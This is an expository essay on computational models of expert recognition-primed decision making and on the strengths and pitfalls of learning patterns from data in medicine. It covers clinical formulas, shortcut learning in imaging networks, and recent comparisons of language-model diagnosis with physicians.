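The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy objected that there is no evidence for separate stages, and that experts often reason slowly, as chess masters do when they look several moves ahead. Stuart Dreyfus had already argued that chess is a special case, because a player can grasp a future position as fully as the present one. But the fire commander at the overpass also looked ahead when he pictured his crew turning the woman over to fit a harness. So experts seem to do more deliberate thinking than the Dreyfus brothers' account suggests, even when they are in a hurry.

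Another reply is that experts do not follow rules, but programs do not have to either. A program can store past cases and respond to a new one according to how much it resembles them. Thomson, Lebiere and colleagues (2015), in *A general instance-based learning framework for studying intuitive decision-making*, do this with ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. Each stored case has a level of activation, which rises if the case has come up often or recently and if it closely matches the present situation. The model also adds some random noise to this level. The more active a case is, the more likely the model is to retrieve it, and it can also blend the answers from several cases. Thomson and colleagues argue that intuition works this way, and that this account meets the conditions Kahneman and Klein set out.

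Critics say such models merely make their designers' intuitions explicit. Thomson and colleagues reply that this is useful because it makes a designer's theory testable. They add that a designer has less freedom when the task determines what each stored case contains.

A program that works from stored cases does not need the expert's rules, but part of the Dreyfus argument still applies to it. Each case is a list of features, and somebody has to decide which features to record. If an expert takes in a situation as a whole, the list may leave out whatever the expert was responding to.

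### A simulated driver with a memory

Stanard, Walter Warwick and their colleagues built their driver on a model of memory that the psychologist Douglas Hintzman published in 1986. Most theories assume that people form a general idea of, say, a red light from the many they have seen. In Hintzman's model, memory keeps a separate trace of every experience and compares a new situation with all of them at once. Each trace gets a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no resemblance and negative if most features are opposite. The model cubes each score and adds up the results:

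familiarity = S₁³ + S₂³ + … + Sₙ³

The cubed scores also determine what the model recalls, because each trace contributes its content in proportion to its cubed similarity. Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light has six relevant memories. In one, which has a similarity of 0.9, the driver stopped. In the other five, which each have a similarity of 0.5, the driver went through. The close match contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 in favour of stopping, and the other five contribute 5 × 0.5³ = 0.625 in favour of going, so the model stops. Without cubing, going would have won by 2.5 to 0.9.

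Cubing therefore lets one very similar case outweigh several vaguely similar ones, though enough of the weaker cases can still outweigh it. A sixth memory at 0.5 would raise the total for going to 0.75, and the model would drive on.

In Stanard and colleagues' version, the simulated driver samples a few cues, including the colour of the light, its distance, cross traffic and the presence of police. Its memory returns a recommended action, such as stopping or keeping the same speed, and a set of expectations, such as that the light is about to change. The driver then samples the road again. If the expectations hold, it carries out the action and stores what happened, with a score for how well it went. If they fail, it starts again with fresh cues. This is a simple version of the check that led the fire officer to order his crew out of the burning house.

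The researchers were still testing how closely the program resembled human drivers when they published, so the paper is evidence only that recognition from stored cases can be programmed. They had also simplified the task considerably by leaving out goals, pedestrians and turning traffic. The distance to the light had only two values, depending on whether the car had reached the point of no return. The program was given this information and did not have to judge the point itself, which is probably the most skilled part of approaching a traffic light.

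### RPDAgent

*Modeling the Decision Process of a Joint Task Force Commander* (Sokolowski, 2003) describes a fuller attempt to turn Klein's recognition-primed decision model into software. The program, RPDAgent, plays the commander of a joint task force, a senior general or admiral in charge of forces from more than one service. The US military could use such a program because a large simulated exercise could require several hundred people to play roles, and the National Research Council had criticised existing decision programs as rigid and predictable. Sokolowski wanted RPDAgent to decide as officers do, with the same variety, even if its decisions were not the best possible.

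He tested it on an amphibious assault with four decisions. The commander first chooses one of four beaches, and then a time to land. Next, enemy troops move unexpectedly, and the commander can keep to the plan, go early or change beach. Finally, the landing force meets heavy opposition and takes more casualties than expected, and the commander must continue or withdraw.

For each type of decision, the program stores a frame, a record of the relevant cues, goals and possible actions. One cue for choosing a beach is its hydrography, which combines reefs, water depth, anchorage, tides and currents. The program scores each of these from 0 to 2 and adds the scores. The beach Bravo has no reef, moderate depth, a good anchorage, small tides and a moderate current, so it scores 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 out of 10.

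Officers don't usually think in such numbers, so the program converts each score into one of three categories: unsatisfactory, marginal or satisfactory. The categories are fuzzy, meaning they overlap. A hydrography score of 2, for example, has a 60 per cent chance of counting as unsatisfactory and a 40 per cent chance of counting as marginal, and the program draws a random number to choose between them. It may therefore judge the same beach differently on different runs.

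The program then ranks the beaches by their total cue scores and checks the top one against two goals, accomplishing the mission and minimising casualties. For each goal, it gives every relevant cue 2 points if it is satisfactory, 1 if it is marginal and none if it is unsatisfactory. In Sokolowski's example, the mission goal depends on five cues and scores 8 out of 10, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of counting as satisfactory. If both goals count as satisfactory, the program chooses the beach.

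If they are not, it multiplies the goal scores by a risk setting, which runs from 1 for a cautious commander to 2 for a bold one, and checks again. If the beach still fails, the program moves on to the next. If no beach passes, it gives a default decision, which here is to call off the assault.

The program follows Klein's model in considering one option at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough, but it barely implements other parts of the model. To recognise the situation, it searches by keyword for the type of decision the user requested. The frame does not include expectations. The risk setting is used in place of mental simulation, but multiplying a score is very different from imagining what would happen to a crew on a beach. The setting can also make the check very lenient. With the setting at 2, a mission goal that scored 5 out of 10 would double to 10 and count as satisfactory.

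Thirty officers of middle to senior rank, 21 of them American and nine from NATO-affiliated countries, worked through the scenario. Sokolowski then ran the program 200 times, with 30 sets of decisions in each run, and compared its average with the number of officers who chose each option.

| Decision | Option | Officers | Program's average | Passed 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing site | Alpha | 0 | 0 | not testable |
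| | Bravo | 21 | 21.7 | yes |
| | Charlie | 4 | 4.0 | yes |
| | Delta | 5 | 4.3 | no |
| Timing | 36 hours | 2 | 1.9 | no |
| | 48 hours | 27 | 27.0 | yes |
| | 72 hours | 1 | 1.1 | no |
| | 96 hours | 0 | 0 | not testable |
| Enemy troops move | Keep to the plan | 7 | 7.4 | yes |
| | Go early | 21 | 20.8 | yes |
| | Change beach | 2 | 1.8 | no |
| Heavy losses | Continue | 21 | 22.1 | yes |
| | Withdraw | 9 | 7.9 | no |

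Sokolowski had decided to treat an option as equivalent if the program's average was reliably within 20 per cent of the officers' number. All 11 options that could be tested passed, but only six passed with a stricter limit of 10 per cent. The averages for Delta and withdrawal fell outside that limit. The averages for the other three failures fell inside it, but too close to the limit for the statistical test to rule out a larger difference.

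The test treats the officers' numbers as exact. Five of the 30 chose Delta, but if Sokolowski had asked another 30 officers with the same training, three or seven might easily have chosen it by chance. Either difference would exceed even the 20 per cent limit, so the program matched this group more closely than a second group of officers might have done.

The program also relied on information from the 30 officers who took the test. Sokolowski took most of the cues from histories of amphibious assaults between the Second World War and the Gulf War, and a specialist checked them. He then used the officers' questionnaire answers about how they made each decision to confirm the cues and add new ones. He changed the original cues extensively for the decision to continue or withdraw. A personality test rated 29 of the officers as inclined to take risks, so he set the program's risk value at 2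 for every run.

Another problem is that he compared group totals, not individual decisions. Dice weighted to choose Bravo 21 times in 30, Charlie four times and Delta five times would, over many runs, match the officers better than RPDAgent did, without any information about the beaches. RPDAgent does use descriptions of the beaches, which is an advantage over dice, but showing that advantage would require new beaches or a new scenario, and Sokolowski had only one scenario. The program's choices also varied for a different reason than the officers' did. He attributes the officers' disagreements to differences in their experience and in how they read the situation. The program had the same stored experience and risk setting on every run, so its choices varied because of random numbers.

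Sokolowski added a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. Five retired generals each looked at 20 sets of four decisions and labelled each set "human", "computer" or "can't tell". They chose "can't tell" 74 times out of 100. They identified 15 of the other 26 sets correctly, where guessing would give about 13. Sokolowski compared each general's correct answers with the ten out of 20 that guessing would produce, which counts every "can't tell" as a mistake and makes the generals look worse than chance. The 26 definite answers are a fairer basis, and they still give no sign that the generals could tell the difference. But each set showed only four decisions, without reasons, and the weighted dice would probably have fooled the generals as well.

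RPDAgent could still be useful for its original purpose, since an exercise may only need an opponent whose decisions are plausible and hard to predict. RPDAgent is much weaker evidence that a program can advise a real commander, because nobody assessed whether the officers' or the program's decisions were good.

### Sharing the recognition with a team

A group at Pennsylvania State University designed a program called R-CAST to work beside officers, whereas RPDAgent was meant to replace them in an exercise. *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2005) describes R-CAST, which runs as one or more software agents, each with a role in the team.

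An R-CAST agent stores each experience in four parts: cues, goals, a plan and expectations. In one experience, the cues are enemy units moving in parallel towards an airport. The goals are to protect the airport and speed up supplies, and the experience includes a plan for doing so. The agent keeps checking the expectations while it carries out the plan, and has to decide again if the enemy units disappear or change their pattern of movement. It reconsiders its whole store of experiences if a crucial expectation fails, but only refines its current reading of the situation if the failure is less important.

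The agent chooses the experience with the most cues that match the present facts. It then checks that the plan can start, adds the plan's expected effects to its model of the world, and checks whether the goals would be met. This is a much simplified mental simulation, but unlike RPDAgent's multiplication, it at least considers the consequences of acting.

Agents can share the work of recognising a situation because each one's list of cues shows what information it lacks. Teammates with similar experiences can send that information without being asked, and the agent can request it from others. Once the agent has recognised a situation, it tells the team so that others can also watch for signs that it was wrong. A human partner can follow the agent's progress on a screen and override it. In an example from *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, by Fan,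 McNeese and colleagues, an agent expects two crowds to stay apart, detects that they are starting to merge and prepares to adapt its plan. Its human partner may decide to collect more information first. Being able to correct the agent while it is still assessing the situation gives the person more influence than approving a finished recommendation would.

For their first comparison, Fan and colleagues used a computer game in which a team moves supplies by road from an airport while enemy units attack. The three roles are identifying approaching units, destroying enemies with a tank and driving the supply truck. Six teams consisted of graduate students. In another six, agents identified units and drove the truck, while an agent and a student together controlled the tank. Each team played at nine different speeds.

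The teams with agents destroyed significantly more enemies, and their advantage grew as the game got faster. At top speed, the task was almost impossible for the students alone, but the teams with agents still destroyed 36 per cent of enemy units. They did not deliver significantly more supplies (p = 0.211, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five).

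Agents do not have to move a mouse or open windows, which may explain much of their advantage at high speed. Although the experiment was on programmed recognition, the researchers had a person recognise the movement patterns, because people are generally better at spatial reasoning. The student at the tank only had to watch how the enemy units were moving and press a button for the pattern, and the agent then worked out what to do about it.

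A larger experiment had the agents do more of the recognition. The players were mostly student officers in the US Army's reserve training programme, and they had to deal with roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents in a city, with up to 12 threats at a time. Ten teams had two people, one handling intelligence and one sending out units. In the other ten, one agent did the intelligence work and another advised the only human player, who sent out the units. The advising agent coloured the threats by priority, showed how many units each one needed, suggested which to send and marked any important buildings near the target.

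The teams with agents did better overall (p = 0.025). Their average score was 5.7, compared with 4.7 for the human teams, when reports arrived every 15 seconds, and 2.8 compared with 2.0 when they arrived every five seconds. Players with agents issued about 33 orders per game, and players without them about 24, according to *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2006), which seems to be an earlier report of the same experiment.

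It is hard to say how much of this came from recognition. The all-human teams did not see the priority colours or the number of units needed, and no team had these aids without R-CAST. An ordinary program could have filled in the number of units from the researchers' fixed table of requirements. According to the earlier report, the all-human teams also played first, and the researchers built what they learned from those players into the agents' advice. The result supports giving a busy officer this kind of help, but it does not isolate the benefit of Klein's model.

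The agents' help also seemed to have a drawback. Whenever players sent units to a target, they were supposed to tick the important buildings nearby. The agent could do this for them, but its information was up to 15 seconds old, and it did not allow for targets that had moved since. When the number of threats rose from nine to 12, the share of these checks that players got wrong rose from about 26 to 38 per cent in teams with agents, but fell from about 61 to 54 per cent in all-human teams. Fan and colleagues believe that the players with agents had come to rely too much on the recommendations and no longer judged the movement for themselves, though they did not test this explanation directly. Even at their worst, these players made fewer mistakes than the players without agents.

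### Cues that nobody listed

All of these programs depend on a list of cues that people drew up in advance. RPDAgent's frame for choosing a beach has nine cues, from the shape of the beach to the quality of the intelligence. An officer who saw in a photograph of Bravo that the local fishing boats had all moved away might suspect that the fishermen knew something. The program has no cue for fishing boats, so Bravo's score would stay the same. The program would not warn anyone either, because it reports a lack of experience only if the user asks for a type of decision missing from its database.

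Expectations help to some extent, but they depend on the list too. In the house with the basement fire, a program designed like R-CAST could not have recognised that the quiet was strange unless someone had already thought to include sound on it.

Interviews like those with the neonatal nurses can reveal new cues, which a programmer could add to the list in a program for the ward. Each addition requires a nurse who has noticed the cue, an interviewer who can help the nurse describe it and some way of measuring it. Even then, some of a nurse's impression of a baby's colour may be lost when it is reduced to three categories.

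A program can also find the patterns itself. Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane (2015), in *A Question of Balance*, did this with CHREST, a program based on the theory that chess masters remember positions as chunks. Its agents move around a grid and earn points by pushing tiles into holes. They begin with no patterns. As they play, they store arrangements, such as a tile three squares to the north with a hole one square to the east, and link them to moves that led to a reward. Using these patterns improved the agents' performance by up to 36.5 per cent.

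No expert had to tell the agents which arrangements mattered, but the programmers had decided that an arrangement could consist only of tiles, holes, other agents and their positions. Tiles in this world vanish after a while. If they changed colour just before vanishing, a person playing the game would probably notice within minutes, but the agents never would, because they cannot record colour.

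## What learning patterns from data gains and what it misses

A hospital that wants to predict infections in newborn babies can give a learning algorithm the records of thousands of earlier babies and let it find which measurements tended to come before an infection. This is automated pattern extraction, which means finding predictive regularities in data without an expert naming the cues, so the hospital's nurses don't have to put their tacit knowledge into words. The result may be a formula that adds up a few test results or a language model with billions of adjustable numbers.

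The algorithm still depends on what somebody recorded. It will also use a medically senseless cue as readily as a sensible one if both predict the answer equally well in the records.

### Consistency

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to whether offenders would commit another crime. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the clinicians' information. Meehl thought one cause was that clinicians discussing a particular person neglected how common each outcome was. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000 and found a less one-sided result. The two methods did roughly equally well in about half of the studies, but clinicians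 did clearly better in only eight.

In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients, and each had scores on 11 scales. Goldberg then used regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each scale. This produced 29 formulas, each imitating one clinician and built without using the patients' true diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

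A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same profile on two different days may judge it differently, perhaps because of tiredness or because the previous patient was very ill. Such variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the judgments less accurate. The formula keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scales and leaves the variation out. If everything the formula leaves out is pure chance, then

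clinician's accuracy = formula's accuracy × √(share of the variation in the clinician's judgments that the formula reproduces)

where accuracy means correlation with the true diagnosis. For example, if a formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the diagnosis and reproduces 64 per cent of the variation in a clinician's judgments, the clinician's own correlation is 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4.

Formulas that copied clinicians' judgments were only slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves. *Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, 1974) reports an average correlation of 0.28 for Goldberg's clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas that copied them. Formulas with random weights, restricted only so that each scale counted in the right direction, reached 0.30, and equal weights reached 0.34. The clinicians' weighting of the scales therefore added almost nothing, and most of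 the benefit came from using sensible cues consistently. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46, so learning from outcomes improved accuracy much more than copying the clinicians did.

A formula can leave out relevant information as well as chance variation. A doctor who departs from her usual rule because a patient's hands are trembling is using a cue that the formula lacks. Goldberg's clinicians had only the test profile, so they could not use such cues.

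A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, but systems built on language models may not. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran a commercial diagnostic system called Doctorina twice on 150 simulated patients. In 22 cases, its main diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis on one run but not the other. Technical failures explain some of these, but the runs still differed in 17 of the 143 cases where both worked. Doctorina questions each patient, so it may have asked different things the second time, as a doctor might. A hospital could run such a system several times and take the most common answer, but this would not correct a mistake it makes on every run.

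### Cues that people had not noticed

Learning from data can also reveal cues that experts do not use. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients. Eye doctors could not tell a man's retina from a woman's, and had little reason to try. The network could, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means it gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97 per cent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

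The network's output did not show which features it had used, and heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced it gave only rough hints. In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues turned such hints into cues that people can use. They trained a similar network, looked at its heat maps and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these held up in one new set of images and five in another. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex before the training and did much better afterwards. A doctor can learn a patient's sex by asking, so these cues have little medical use, but the same method might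 work for the early signs of a disease.

How networks predict race from X-rays has been harder to explain. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists cannot see race in such images. Body mass, breast density and differences in disease did not account for the networks' accuracy. The networks still predicted race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could hardly tell they were X-rays.

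In 2024, William Lotter partly explained how the networks predicted race from chest X-rays. The settings that technicians used to take and process the images influenced the predictions, and these settings differed between groups of patients in the data. So some of what looked like a hidden feature of the body reflected how the hospital had X-rayed people. We can't tell from a high score which of the two a network has used. The retinal differences became credible only after Delavari and colleagues had described them in words and measured them in new images.

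### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. It became far stronger than any person, so it may recognise patterns that no grandmaster knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of these patterns and teach them to people.

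The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. They found these directions by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Many of the resulting concepts were either familiar to people or useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They checked whether each concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which would suggest it was new. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions.

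In the final test, four leading grandmasters first worked without help on puzzles built around the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles, though some improved much more than others.

With so few players, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The grandmasters may have partly learned to guess what sort of move AlphaZero tends to make, and the test did not show that they won more games. Still, the test suggests that experts can learn a machine's patterns from examples, much as they learned their own, even if nobody can name the pattern.

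Chess is also unusually well suited to learning patterns from data, because everything relevant is on the board and a program can play millions of games and learn the exact result of each. A hospital cannot treat the same patient over and over from the same starting point to compare treatments.

### Diagnosis from written cases

Language models have learned medicine mainly from text, and they now do very well on text-based tasks. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Four of the experiments produced the following results.

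| Task | o1 model | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score for written reasoning on 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Median score on five cases about managing a patient | 89% | 34% |
| Median score on six diagnostic cases | 97% | 74% |
| Exact or very close diagnosis of 76 emergency patients, at triage | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| The same patients, when an emergency doctor saw them | 72% | 62% and 53% |
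| The same patients, on admission | 82% | 79% and 70% |

In another experiment, the model read 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 52 per cent. Some of these cases may have been in its training data, but it did not do significantly worse on cases published after that data was collected. In the sixth experiment, on estimating how likely a disease is before and after a test, the model was only slightly better than the older GPT-4. The clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's, which fits Goldberg's explanation of why formulas beat people.

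The model's advantage varied by task. On the six diagnostic cases, the difference between the model and physicians was just short of statistical significance. The model was also not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which matter most for patient safety. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), described the model's abilities as superhuman throughout, but the published version dropped the word from its title.

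The emergency cases are the most realistic part of the study. The researchers gave the model and two senior physicians real patient records from a Boston hospital, without tidying them up, and asked for second opinions. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the model. At triage, the model was right or very close for 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, the better physician was right or very close for only two fewer patients than the model.

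None of the three was treating these patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that referred to emergency room decisions, because the task was to suggest diagnoses afterwards. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

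Another problem with written cases is that a person has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen what to mention. Much of the pattern recognition may happen in making that choice. Even the untidy emergency records contained only what nurses and doctors thought worth noting.

### Diagnosis when the system has to ask

In newer evaluations, the system has to collect the information itself. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that discuss a case, ask questions and order medical tests. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that it diagnosed 83 per cent of a set of hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for general practitioners and internists. The tests it chose also had lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

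The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They worked alone with reference materials, and none were specialists, although specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. The discussion between agents also explains little of the result, since OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9 per cent on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt and no discussion. The main effect of the discussion was to cut the estimated cost of each case by about $3,000, from $8,400.

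Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina and four general language models with eight physicians, three of them still in training. Each questioned simulated patients in Polish. Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for Kimi K3, 74 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 57 per cent for the physicians. Physicians who reviewed the plans also rated the AI systems' proposed tests and treatments more highly. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, so Doctorina's narrow lead over the other systems needs independent confirmation. The researchers had less commercial motive to favour the general models, which also beat the physicians.

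All five AI systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case did too. The cases that are hardest for AI systems may therefore also be the hardest for physicians, more so in medicine than in recognising distorted pictures. But the cases were synthetic, and some may have been too ambiguous for anyone to diagnose.

A system can reach the correct diagnosis without collecting the evidence for it. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinician-written consultations, with another language model playing the patient. To pass, a model had to reach the right diagnosis, ask about every essential topic and use every required tool, for example to order a test. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7 per cent of the consultations but passed only 29.4 per cent, the highest pass rate of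 any model. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84 per cent correctly but used all the required tools in only 9 per cent.

A single omission counts as failure, so the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors would meet the same standard. The gap is still worrying, because a model that guesses the usual disease from the usual complaint will generally be right but will be wrong about the unusual patient whom the missing test would have identified. Having to talk to the patient also affected models differently. GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than when it worked from a full written summary, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's was 35 points lower.

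### Live patients

Tests with real patients are rarer, and their results are more modest. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults described their complaint to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one.

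Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90 per cent of cases and put it among its first three suggestions in 75 per cent. Evaluators who did not know which answers came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians at the appointments in their diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. But they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

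This does not show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and they could then question and examine the patient themselves. With 100 patients, the study might also have missed a moderate difference. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and good English.

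AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models outperform, so its results may understate what a current system could do. The smaller advantage over doctors cannot be attributed to live patients alone, because the written tests used other systems and harder cases. For now, the evidence that AI systems diagnose better than doctors comes from written and simulated cases, and the AMIE study supports only the claim that the two perform roughly similarly in ordinary clinic visits.

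### Asthma patients who seemed safe

A program can predict outcomes accurately and still give dangerous advice. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several programs on data from pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate program was a neural network. Another program produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

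In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a program that learned from patient data that people with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. The program had learned how patients fared with the care they received, while the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. If the hospital had sent asthma patients home as low-risk, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

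The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way to see what other similar patterns it contained.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from some pairs of features, and draws each contribution as a graph. A doctor can look through the graphs, see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and correct that contribution. The model was about as accurate as methods that are much harder to interpret. Its graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, presumably for similar reasons. Deleting asthma from the data before training works less well, because features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, can then lower the predicted risk instead.

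This repair depends on a doctor noticing that a graph looks wrong, so a misleading pattern that agrees with medical opinion would go uncorrected. Telling the program which treatment each patient received might not help either. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, no algorithm could work out from the records what would have happened to them on an ordinary ward.

Testing a program after a hospital has started to use it may not reveal that it harms patients. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2025), by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, gives the example of a program that predicts how long cancer patients will live. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but radiotherapy also helps them most. If doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor prediction, those patients die even sooner, and the program appears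 to have been right. To find out whether a program helps, a hospital has to compare what happens to patients with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial.

Doctors' behaviour can shape both the outcome and the label, which is the answer a program learns to predict. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) points out that its current definition in children includes cases where infection is only suspected. In practice, "suspected" means that a doctor ordered a test for microbes, and doctors order too many of these tests. A program trained on this label partly learns to predict when doctors suspect infection. The paper also describes programs that treat a laboratory result as available as soon as a nurse takes the sample. Such a program does well on old records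 but cannot work on a ward, where the result arrives hours later.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

A doctor can check a list of features for suspicious ones, but a network trained on images may use any information in the pixels. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from NIH. The networks could also identify an image's source more than 99.9 per cent of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

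This made the hospital a shortcut. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would reach an AUC of 0.86. The network trained on both sets of images scored 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only 0.82 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, so testing it only on images from the first two would not have revealed the problem.

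In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues showed that a network could predict from knee X-rays, somewhat better than chance, whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Knees do not reveal a person's diet, so the network had presumably picked up traces of the clinic, the equipment or the type of patient that happened to correlate with eating habits.

Cropping out the markers removes one shortcut, but scanners also differ in contrast and sharpness, and the network can use those differences instead. Developers can also balance the data so that each hospital contributes the same proportion of sick patients and knowing the hospital no longer helps, but this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Training on images from many hospitals makes any one hospital's peculiarities less useful. In Zech and colleagues' data, however, adding a second hospital created the shortcut, because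 pneumonia was much more common there.

Developers can also penalise a network during training if the unwanted cue can be detected in its internal representation. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such corrections on networks that used race, sex or age as shortcuts. The corrections reduced unfair differences between groups on data like the training data, but the benefit often disappeared at other hospitals.

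Larger models still rely on shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers removed the images from medical test questions that should have required them. Leading models, including GPT-5, often answered correctly anyway, so they must have used clues in the wording or knowledge of which answers are common. A hospital's most dependable protection is probably to test a system on its own recent patients before relying on it, and again whenever the hospital changes its scanners or the patients it admits. Such a test can show that the system fails there even if nobody can find the shortcut responsible.

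### What never reached the record

A model can go wrong by relying on a shortcut, which is a cue in the data that should not count, or by missing a relevant cue that nobody recorded. More data can help expose a shortcut, because a cue that depends on one hospital's markers will fail at another. More data will not help with the unrecorded cue if the new records also omit it.

The o1 study used only text. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues note that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Thomas Buckley adds that a physician may need to physically examine the patient, and that some of this is still hard or impossible for AI. If a nurse feels that a baby has gone limp but writes down only its temperature, a program trained on such notes cannot learn what limpness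 indicates.

Sometimes a program's designers discard available information that it needs. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are identical at one moment. A program given only those measurements must make the same prediction for both, although one patient may be ready to go home and the other may soon need intensive care. The designers can solve this by including the patients' earlier measurements, which would distinguish them.

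Measurements that nobody has taken must be collected before a program can learn from them. Hospitals increasingly use software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues suggest that it could provide a basis for studying what text leaves out. A camera over a cot could record a baby's colour and movements, but developers would then need enough recordings of babies who later fell ill. The new data could also bring new shortcuts. If staff moved the babies they were worried about to cots nearer the nurses' desk, a program might learn to treat the desk in the picture as a sign of illness.

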